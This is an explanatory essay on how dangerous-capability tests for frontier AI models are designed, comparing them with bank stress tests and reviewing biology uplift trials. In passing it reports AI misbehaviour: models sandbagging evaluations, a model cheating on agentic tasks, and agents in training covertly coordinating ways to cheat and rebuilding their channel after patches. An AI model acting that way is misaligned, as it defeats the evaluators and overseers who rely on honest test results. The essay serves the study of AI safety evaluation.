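# How dangerous-capability tests for frontier AI models are designed: severity, time horizon and feedback

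## Dangerous-capability tests and the three choices in their design

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, or the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's 2024 programme of tests on its Gemini 1.0 models was an early broad attempt. It is now of historical interest only, because current models are far stronger.

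Dangerous-capability tests help a developer decide, before any harm occurs, whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Evaluators cannot stage the harm itself, so they test the model on a stand-in. They must choose how severe a scenario to pose, how much time to allow, and whether the environment responds to the model's actions. These choices limit what any result can show.

### From threat model to decision

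Test design starts with a threat model, which describes how an actor with given skills and resources could use an AI model's help to cause a specific harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member developers do this. They pick a broad domain such as biological weapons, write detailed scenarios with specialists, and build tests from the scenarios.

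Each developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. METR, a non-profit that itself tests models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies contain thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help that lets a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying such a model. The "Critical" threshold includes help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report of a model's test results) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its CB-1 threshold concerns known weapons and people with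 a basic technical background, while CB-2 concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

The Forum describes several ways to test a model against such a threshold. The cheapest is a relative assessment, which compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged. Anthropic (2026) used this method to place Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold for automated AI research, because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A mistake in judging Mythos 5 would therefore also affect the judgment of Sonnet 5. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe an actor lacks and would need to cause the harm, such as laboratory technique for a novice. It fails if the experts chose the wrong skill. A threat simulation reproduces a large part of the path to harm, for instance by having novices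 attempt a series of steps with and without the model. It is the most direct method and by far the most expensive, and the Forum cautions that a negative result may reflect statistical noise or the design of the experiment.

The connection between thresholds and tests looks like the weakest part of the process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one threshold in Anthropic's earlier policy had a quantitative definition, and that Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure that one. It recommended that thresholds correspond to the tests developers actually run.

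The decision does not follow mechanically either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a few partners for cyber defence, but noted that its policy had not required this. In June 2026 Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

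Designing these tests requires some view of how much danger a model adds. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, describes this as marginal risk, the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. It pictures a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder made of the expertise, money, materials and access the actor already has. The model may add rungs to the ladder. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice, who has no centrifuges, and perhaps rather more for a state with a nuclear industry.

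Developers measure marginal risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares new models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares them with those available in 2023. If the baseline moved forward with every release, developers would miss a slow accumulation of risk, because each model would add only a little to the one before. But a fixed baseline can overstate the risk a new model adds by including help that attackers already get elsewhere.

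### Ability, tendency and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use, because a malicious user may push it into behaving differently. CSIS points out that a model that obediently helps such a user is dangerous without being misaligned, since it is still doing what its user intends.

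Propensity tests measure what a model does when nobody pushes it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on virology questions as evidence of ability and, under a separate heading, measures the model's propensity to give answers that contradict its own stored knowledge. Safeguard tests measure whether refusals, filters and other barriers hold when somebody tries to get around them.

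The security company Gray Swan maintains the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has current examples of both. In November 2026, it listed a 6.2% chance that a single attempt would break the safeguards against biological misuse on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. It also reported that the model, working as an agent (over many steps, with tools), cheated to complete an ordinary task in 8.0% of runs. The first figure measures safeguards and the second a tendency, so neither shows how much the model could contribute to a weapon.

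In practice, a test of one of these properties can be affected by the others. A model that refuses a virology question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates well but will do worse at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate. Evaluators therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, from which the developer has removed the training to refuse. Safeguard tests also have gaps. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

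Judging overall risk requires knowing more than what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that capability tests assess the hazard, while propensity tests assess how likely the hazard is to lead to harm. It adds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Why a result is a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a sound test task can do that task, but one that fails may still have the ability. It may have failed because of a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or an exhausted budget, or because it deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging.

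Elicitation raises that bound towards the true level through better prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. The gain can be large. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance in one automated evaluation when it ran in an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools and organises its work) instead of the standard one. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, it would have reported less than half the performance the model reached with the experimental one.

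In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators may create this gap by allowing less compute, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model. The Forum proposes matching what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, and either leaving a margin or giving the result an expiry date, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a release.

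The bound applies only to the task in the test. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, which would inflate its score. Even if it has not, success at a proxy task does not establish that the model could cause the harm the proxy represents. Ziosi and colleagues note more generally that capability tests cover what a model can do and do not directly measure risk.

### Rule-out tests and saturation

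A rule-out test is deliberately easier than the real threat. Developers choose exercises that they expect anyone capable of a particular attack to solve. If that expectation is right, a model that cannot solve the exercises cannot carry out the attack, and the developer can stop testing there. A model that solves them may or may not be able to carry out the attack. Because poor elicitation can make a capable model fail, a rule-out is only as reliable as the effort put into elicitation and the margin by which the exercises are easier than the attack.

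A rule-out test also stops being useful once it is saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when differences in score no longer separate models of different ability. With a rule-out test, this usually happens because models solve nearly every task, so the test no longer sets an upper bound on their ability.

Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores at which Anthropic's rule-out tests for AI research stopped giving a clear answer. These tests were made up of shorter tasks and served as "early proxies" for Anthropic's threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic relied instead on impressions of the model's work on long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could fully automate such a job with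 current or near-future scaffolding, although some thought that it might already be able to with sufficiently powerful tooling. A survey of 16 of the developer's own employees is weak evidence for a safety decision, and Anthropic itself wrote that confident rule-outs were becoming increasingly difficult. Since revising its policy in February 2026, it has put less weight on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". For Mythos Preview, in April, it relied on trends in past performance, which it called highly noisy, and on reports from internal users, which it called inherently subjective.

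The obvious remedy for a saturated test is a harder one, if evaluators can build one fast enough. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes another remedy that uses transcripts, the full records of what models did on the saturated test. Evaluators collect transcripts from reference models of known ability and use them to estimate a new model's ability from its own transcripts. Transcripts can add information to the scores because two models with the same score may have reached it in very different ways.

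### False reassurance and false alarm

A test can fail to detect a dangerous capability or wrongly indicate that a model has one. The Forum advises developers to err towards further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing.

That is surely right at the stage where a false alarm takes up a week of evaluators' work. The comparison is harder at release. After false reassurance, a developer releases a model without adequate safeguards, and withdrawing it later helps against risks that build up gradually but not against sudden, severe harm. After a false alarm, a developer blocks or withholds help that biologists and network defenders could have used safely. For this reason, CSIS argues against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily. It notes that Hugging Face, an AI company that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, reported using AI to reconstruct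 more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

A test's design affects how often it misses dangerous models and how often it flags harmless ones. A test that counts only success in a long, realistic simulation as a warning will miss some dangerous models, while one that counts a good score on a quiz will flag many harmless ones.

### Severity

Severity is how close a test comes to the hardest and most harmful version of its threat model. It depends on the actor, the target and the share of the path to harm that the test covers.

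A trial with novices is relevant to CB-1 but hardly to CB-2, for which Anthropic compared the model with top-tier research teams. The target might be a known pathogen or a new one, or it might be a practice machine with planted flaws or a network that people are defending. Virology questions cover a small part of the path, writing a laboratory protocol covers more, and carrying out the protocol at a bench covers still more, but not the release of a weapon.

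Tests can also make an attack look easier than it would be. The Forum notes that benchmarks leave out barriers such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. Even a careful trial gives its participants a laboratory, supplies and a clearly specified goal, all of which an attacker would have to secure alone. So a single test may use a stand-in less severe than the real weapon while giving participants more support than an attacker would have, and its score does not show which error is larger.

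### Time

Time can mean three things in these tests. Task length is how long a skilled human would need to do the model's task. The run budget is the limit on the tokens (fragments of text the model reads and writes), money or hours the model can use in one attempt. The testing window is the calendar time evaluators have with the model before someone makes a decision.

Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's thresholds on short tasks, but the job in the company's definition requires sustained competence over long ones. METR tries to measure that competence with its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it estimates that a model succeeds half the time. A long task is a poor test of sustained competence if the run budget cuts the model off halfway.

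The testing window limits everything else, because elicitation takes time. The Forum estimates that relative assessments take days, and that bottleneck assessments near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, and treats the timeframe as an aspect of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. Developers face time pressure too. Anthropic's slowest biological tests of Mythos Preview were expert red-teaming and an uplift trial (a comparison of people with and without the model's help), and it ran both on an earlier snapshot of the model. When short of time in testing Opus 4.6, it used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation infrastructure.

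### Feedback

A feedback effect occurs when the model's actions cause a change in its surroundings that alters what the model can do next. Feedback effects take four forms.

The simplest feedback is a result that the model can check. For example, a model with a command line can run code to test whether it crashes. Biology offers far less feedback of this kind, since the answer may come only after laboratory work.

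People also react to what the model does. A defender may notice an intrusion and close the way in, or a user may see that the model is stuck and supply what it lacks.

Agents can affect one another. CSIS describes an episode at OpenAI in which agents in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. The company patched the weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their channel for coordinating. Ziosi and colleagues note that most assessments still examine a model in isolation.

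The slowest form is AI that speeds up AI development, so that today's model helps produce a stronger successor. Anthropic sets its threshold at compressing two years of progress into one. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

An example shows how much the first form can matter. If a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the run, it completes 10 steps in 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) and 32 steps in 3% (0.9³²). If the model can see when a step has failed and retry it once, the step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The model then completes 32 steps in 72% of runs (0.99³²). An evaluator whose test hides the errors would therefore report 3% for a model that succeeds 72% of the time when it can see its errors and retry.

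The calculation makes the crude assumption that steps are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next and a retry is as likely to work as a first try. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes long tasks as unfolding over "many interdependent steps", and an early mistake may ruin everything after it. Retries also do nothing for a step that the model cannot do at all. If one step in twenty is impossible for the model and the remaining errors are random slips, the single-try success rate per step is still 90%, but the model with a retry completes 32 steps in only 18% of runs. Dependence can also raise the completion rate. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, the model finishes 32 steps 90% of the time without any retry. If a failed step alerts a defender who shuts the model out, the model gets no second try, and on the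 original assumptions the completion rate drops back to 3%.

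## Bank stress tests that were too mild

Bank supervisors made choices about severity, time horizon and feedback well before AI evaluators did, and several of their tests passed institutions that governments soon had to rescue. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) introduces expert studies that the company gathered on testing in eight other fields. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, wrote the study of bank stress tests.

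### From scenario to capital ratio

Supervisors use stress tests to estimate how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is a bank's equity funding, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The supervisor writes a scenario describing how variables such as unemployment, house prices and share prices would change, then uses economic models to estimate each bank's losses and revenues in each quarter. Finally, the supervisor compares the bank's remaining capital, as a share of its assets, with a required minimum.

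The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) projects banks' capital ratios over nine quarters in its stress tests. *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2024) describes the rule the Fed adopted after the financial crisis, when Tarullo oversaw its supervision of banks. If a bank's projected ratio fell below a minimum in any quarter, the Fed would presumptively object to the bank's planned dividends and share buybacks, so the result depended on the lowest point of the projection.

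Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, and must keep capital of at least 4% of assets. (Real tests also weight assets by risk.) If the scenario costs it $3 billion by the worst quarter, it has $5 billion of capital against $97 billion of assets, or 5.2%, and passes. But other banks may take similar losses and sell the same securities to raise cash. If the resulting fall in prices costs the first bank another $2 billion, its ratio drops to 3.2% and it fails.

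Economists call such knock-on losses second-order effects. They include fire sales like this one, contagion (one bank's failure causing losses at the banks that lent to it) and runs (depositors or lenders rushing to withdraw their money). The bank in the example would pass a test that left out these effects.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress, plus 30% for management and operations risk. Prominent economists concluded that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported capital well above the requirement in all 24 quarters the rule applied. In September 2008 the government took control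 of them, and the Treasury eventually provided them with $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had taken its house prices from a regional slump of the 1980s, in which they fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in the crisis. The timing was arguably a bigger problem than the size of the fall. Prices in OFHEO's scenario rose for the first ten quarters, a period longer than the Fed's entire projection, just when new mortgages become more likely to default.

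The model that predicted defaults from house prices was also out of date. OFHEO had fitted it to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. To test the model separately from the mild scenario, Frame and colleagues gave it the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. It still predicted that about 0.5% of mortgages would default over two years, but the actual rate was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. A harsher scenario alone would therefore not have fixed the test.

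Lending had changed since the 1990s. In the older data, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was below 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have cut its forecast errors by about half during the housing bust. With more variables, such as credit scores, the updated model would have shown a shortage of capital a year before the rescue, even under OFHEO's mild scenario. If it had also used the actual path of house prices, it would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. OFHEO could not have known that path in 2006, but the result shows how much the scenario's severity mattered.

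The main fault was that both the scenario and the loss model were too mild. The ten-year horizon was nominally long enough, but OFHEO applied it only to mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed on the day of the test. Mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage, and no test run in 2006 could have included them. OFHEO also fixed the path of house prices in advance, so it could not examine how prices would change if two companies that held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages got into financial trouble.

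Frame and colleagues are fairly lenient about the scenario, arguing that a worse crisis does not prove the test was flawed, since making failure impossible might cost more than it is worth. They are more critical of the static model, but suggest it may have gone unchanged because the law required OFHEO to publish the whole model, which made any change cumbersome.

### Irish banks and Dexia

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but by November the cost of supporting its banks had helped push Ireland to ask for an international rescue. In March 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland ran a tougher test and found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion. Worsening conditions account for part of the gap, but its size suggests that the European test badly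 underestimated losses on Irish property loans. Again, the main fault was that the test was too mild. It also left out the withdrawal of deposits and other funding that Irish banks suffered in autumn 2010.

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority, the committee's successor, set a minimum capital ratio of 5% for its stress test. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, ended the adverse scenario with 10.4%, but Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it that October. Dexia had paid for long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew as the Greek debt crisis deepened.

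Dexia had twice the required capital, so it would have passed even if the test had assumed a somewhat deeper recession. The test left out feedback, in this case a run by lenders who doubted that Dexia was safe. Its time horizon was also a problem, because a projection in yearly steps cannot capture a bank losing its funding within weeks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without having faced the Fed's stress test. US regulators had reduced the number of banks in the test after 2018. Taking the test might not have helped, because the Fed's severe scenarios in the years before the failure combined a recession with low or falling interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-dated bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Making the scenarios more severe would not have tested the bank for that risk.

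The bank had published estimates in its own accounts of how far the economic value of its equity, roughly the present value of what it owned minus what it owed, would fall if interest rates rose by two percentage points. *Written Testimony of Greg Feldberg* (Feldberg, 2024) reports that the estimated fall was 22% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. An international standard, which US regulators never adopted, treats a bank as an outlier if the fall exceeds 15% of its core capital. The percentages have different denominators, so the comparison is rough, but Feldberg has no doubt that the bank would have breached the standard. By the time the bank failed, the Fed had raised its policy rate by 4.5 percentage points.

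Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, argues that a rising-rate scenario might not have forced the bank to hold more capital, because higher rates would also have increased its interest income. Feldberg notes that Covas has a stake in the matter but thinks he has a point. In 2020, the International Monetary Fund had expressed similar doubts about using stress tests for interest-rate risk.

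However, the extra income depended on depositors staying, and on 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. A nine-quarter projection that assumed stable deposits would have included the income but not the run. The faults were therefore that the scenario had the wrong kind of shock and that feedback was again missing.

### One scenario, repeated every year

Silicon Valley Bank is one example of the weaknesses that Tarullo's paper finds in the Fed's stress tests. The tests rely on one severe scenario, although nobody can predict what will trigger the next crisis. They also leave out second-order effects, as well as market information that might show that a bank has overvalued its assets. Tarullo thinks many of the remedies are well enough established for the Fed to adopt now.

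He doubts that it will. Banks lobby for predictable requirements because they want steady dividends, and public agencies tend towards routine even without lobbying. So he leans, reluctantly, towards separating the annual test from capital requirements. The Fed would raise its fixed requirements to compensate and could then vary the scenarios more freely. But requirements would then respond less to risk, and banks and the Fed might stop taking the test seriously.

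Other supervisors already run more varied tests. Feldberg describes exploratory scenarios at the Bank of England and a European Central Bank (ECB) exercise on the effects of a cyber attack. The Fed added exploratory scenarios in 2024, which are not binding on banks. Feldberg also warns against publishing too much about the models, since banks may then optimise for the test instead of becoming more resilient.

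Microsoft draws a related lesson from banking and cybersecurity, where testing may serve more to produce useful information about risk than to trigger enforcement. That is closer to the system Tarullo would like than to the one he describes, in which a bad result can restrict a bank's dividends. AI developers' policies have the same tension, because a test tied to a capability threshold has consequences and is therefore harder to change.

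### Measuring whether a scenario is severe enough

A supervisor who writes new scenarios needs some way to judge them. A scenario should be severe, but if it is too far-fetched nobody will act on the result. Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, set out the ECB's approach. (Supervisors can also work backwards from a bank's failure to the conditions that would cause it, which is called reverse stress testing.)

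The simplest measure compares a scenario with past recessions. For each variable, such as unemployment, the average of the mild episodes scores 0 and the worst episode scores 100. The ECB can then average the scores, giving more weight to the variables that reduce bank capital the most.

Treating each variable separately ignores that a fall in house prices is more plausible alongside rising unemployment than on its own. Figueres and colleagues use a statistical model of how the variables move together, and measure how far its usual distribution of shocks has to shift to produce the scenario. On their scale, which does not measure probability, 0.5 means no shift and values near 1 mean a very large one. The EU-wide scenario scored 0.81 in 2020, about 0.93 in 2023 and about 0.90 in 2025. The researchers who devised the metric described a scenario at 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible,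 and the ECB team treats 0.8 as a sensible lower bound for a severe scenario.

The same number measures both how severe a scenario is and how implausible it is. It can be used to identify a scenario that is too mild, but the number alone is not enough to determine the point at which a severe scenario becomes absurd.

The ECB team also estimates how badly the economy could do given the financial stress in the scenario, looking at the worst 5%, 10% and 20% of outcomes, and compares the scenario's path for output with those estimates. By this measure, the 2025 scenario was slightly more severe than the 2023 one, which reverses the earlier ranking. Even with decades of economic data, which of two scenarios is more severe can depend on the measure used.

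None of these methods measures how much a bank would lose. Figueres and colleagues point out that rising interest rates can hurt the economy while increasing banks' income. Covas raised the same difficulty about Silicon Valley Bank.

### What carries over to AI

The Fed's first stress test, in early 2009, is the usual example of one that worked. It covered 19 banks and found that ten needed more capital. Judge attributes its credibility partly to the scenario, which drew on economic hardships already under way, and partly to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. She argues that regulators hesitate to run a public test that might expose weaknesses unless they can contain the damage.

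AI evaluators likewise need a plan for a bad result before they will set a demanding test. A developer whose only options are full release and no release has a strong reason to prefer a mild test. That reason is weaker if the developer has already built safeguards and can offer the model to a few trusted partners.

Supervisors test whether a bank survives a shock and worry if it fails, whereas AI evaluators test what a model could do and worry if it succeeds. A harsher recession is therefore the cautious choice for a bank test because more banks fail, but a harder task makes an AI test more lenient if evaluators treat failure as reassurance. This is why developers make rule-out tests easier than the real threat. The closest AI equivalent of a mild recession is a small run budget, poor tools or no chance to correct errors, because each of these can make a dangerous model look harmless.

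AI evaluators also lack a record of losses. OFHEO had two decades of mortgage data and a regional housing slump to work from, and the ECB can compare its scenarios with past recessions. Evaluators have no comparable series of AI-assisted disasters from which to estimate how often a given test score leads to harm, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are too few to provide one. They have to rely instead on expert judgment about threat models. A long record might help less than it seems, though, because mortgage lending changed enough within a few years to make OFHEO's model useless, and AI models change much faster.

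A supervisor can work out from a capital shortfall how much money a bank must raise, but nobody has a similar formula for converting a model's success rate on a cyber test into the strength of the safeguards the model needs.

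## Biological weapons tests, from question sets to a laboratory trial

Evaluators cannot convert a score on a biology test into the probability of an attack either, so they have tried to make the tests more closely resemble the steps of an attack: choosing an agent, obtaining materials, planning the work, carrying it out in a laboratory and releasing the result. The simplest tests cover only the knowledge behind the plan, and more severe ones require a written plan or laboratory work.

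### Questions about biology

Righetti (2024) noted in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that by 2024 AI models scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. Sceptics replied that the models were only repeating what anyone could look up. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had experts write questions that a web search would not answer. The best models of the time did about as well on these as biology PhD students with an hour per question and internet access.

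Such questions leave out the work of getting a procedure to function in a particular laboratory, which often takes professionals several attempts. Troubleshooting questions come closer to testing this, because they describe a procedure and what went wrong, and the model has to find the cause. FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, found that models did much worse than PhD-level researchers on this kind of question, though part of the gap may be because the researchers could use tools and the models could not.

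That gap has since reversed on at least one test. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of multiple-choice questions that virologists wrote to accompany images. Many are about practical laboratory problems, and experts score 22% on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. The VCT can now barely rank the strongest models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

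Even a hard troubleshooting question gives the model a clear description of the problem. A novice would first have to notice that something was wrong and describe it, then carry out the advice with little hands-on practice.

### Written plans

Planning tests cover more of the process, because the model has to connect many steps. Anthropic runs two in which a model works as an agent on a plan for acquiring a pathogen. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But a plan can satisfy a grader and still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic intends to drop a related test for a similar reason. That test asks models to design DNA that would get past the checks run by companies that sell it, and the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not.

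Uplift trials test how well people do a task with a model's help. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply about 34% in the other group, not 47%. That is still a large effect, but the study tested only the writing of a protocol and left out the materials, equipment and manual skill needed to carry it out.

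In October 2024, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Anthropic said it would delay releasing any model that came close to giving significant help with a biological or chemical weapon until it had safeguards in place. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold. Its trials, in which people wrote plans with and without the model, had not established that Opus 4 did so.

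### The argument for harder tests

Righetti argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. Critics can raise a new objection to each success. If a model answers the exam questions, they can say that it cannot troubleshoot, and if it can troubleshoot, they can say that a layperson would not know what to ask. Even if it helped laypeople in a laboratory, they could reply that most terrorists do not have a proper laboratory.

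Developers respond by making the next test a little harder. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify a pause or other burdensome measures. He proposed working backwards from a test that would convince decision-makers. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Experts and decision-makers would agree beforehand which result should trigger action.

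He was largely right about the scores, as the VCT shows. He seems to have been too pessimistic about what developers would do with them, because Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 without any such trial. Filters on biology questions are much less disruptive than a pause, though, and a developer can reasonably adopt a minor precaution on weak evidence. So the argument is strongest for the most disruptive decisions. It also leaves room for easy tests to provide reassurance as long as models fail them, which is how a rule-out test works. Once models pass, an easy test no longer provides that reassurance, but it isn't grounds for much alarm either.

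A reader of the essay also questioned the use of novices. Many people have worked in a laboratory, and if an attacker recruited one of them or paid for lessons under a false pretext, a trial with complete beginners would understate the danger. Another reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. Righetti replied that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk, because people could succeed without the models.

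### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), with Righetti as a senior author, reports a trial that resembles his proposal in several ways. The trial was less demanding in some respects, mainly because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy anything.

| | Righetti's proposal | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
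|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish | Complete five separate tasks that together model the making of a virus |
| Laboratory | Secure, but set up like a garage laboratory | Fully equipped |
| Materials | Participants buy their own, with $50,000 each | Participants choose from a stocked inventory |
| Time | Three months | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
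| Groups | AI mentors or the internet alone | AI models and the internet, or the internet alone |

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

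Participants worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. They had a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The first task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, which formed the core sequence, were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

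Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference far from statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, although the AI group did better on four of the five.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a wider gap that was statistically significant. But excluding people after random assignment means the two groups may no longer be alike.

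Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These 21 results partly repeat one another, because someone who drops out early is missing from every later step, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Still, they suggest that the models helped people start tasks and get further with them, which a count of finished tasks would miss.

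Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help might instead have reduced success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

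### Why the result leaves a wide range open

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated completion, predicting 12% and 27%. Only nine people completed the sequence, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

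If the models really doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, or nine or ten people in the AI group instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even if the models tripled the odds, the trial would miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

A much larger trial could have settled the matter. The number of people needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the groups. To detect a doubling of the odds from 6.6%, a standard approximation gives about 440 people per group. For the rates the researchers expected, the same approximation gives close to their figure of 75.

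This weakens the argument that harder tests would settle the question. Success on a harder task is more convincing evidence, but fewer people succeed, and a trial with few successes doesn't justify either alarm or reassurance. Evaluators could choose a task that a fair share of the internet group can finish, record progress step by step, or pay for more people and more time. The first option makes the test easier again, which Righetti wanted to avoid.

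The trial was also out of date when the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. The last session was on 22 August 2025. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, and in November it announced a much stronger model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When a trial takes eight weeks in the laboratory and six months to analyse and publish, developers cannot use its results to decide whether to release the models it tests.

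Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case. Better tools and more practised users might get more from the same models. However, the researchers gave participants a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, so the trial does not show that the few who succeeded could have done the whole job alone.

### Feedback between user and model

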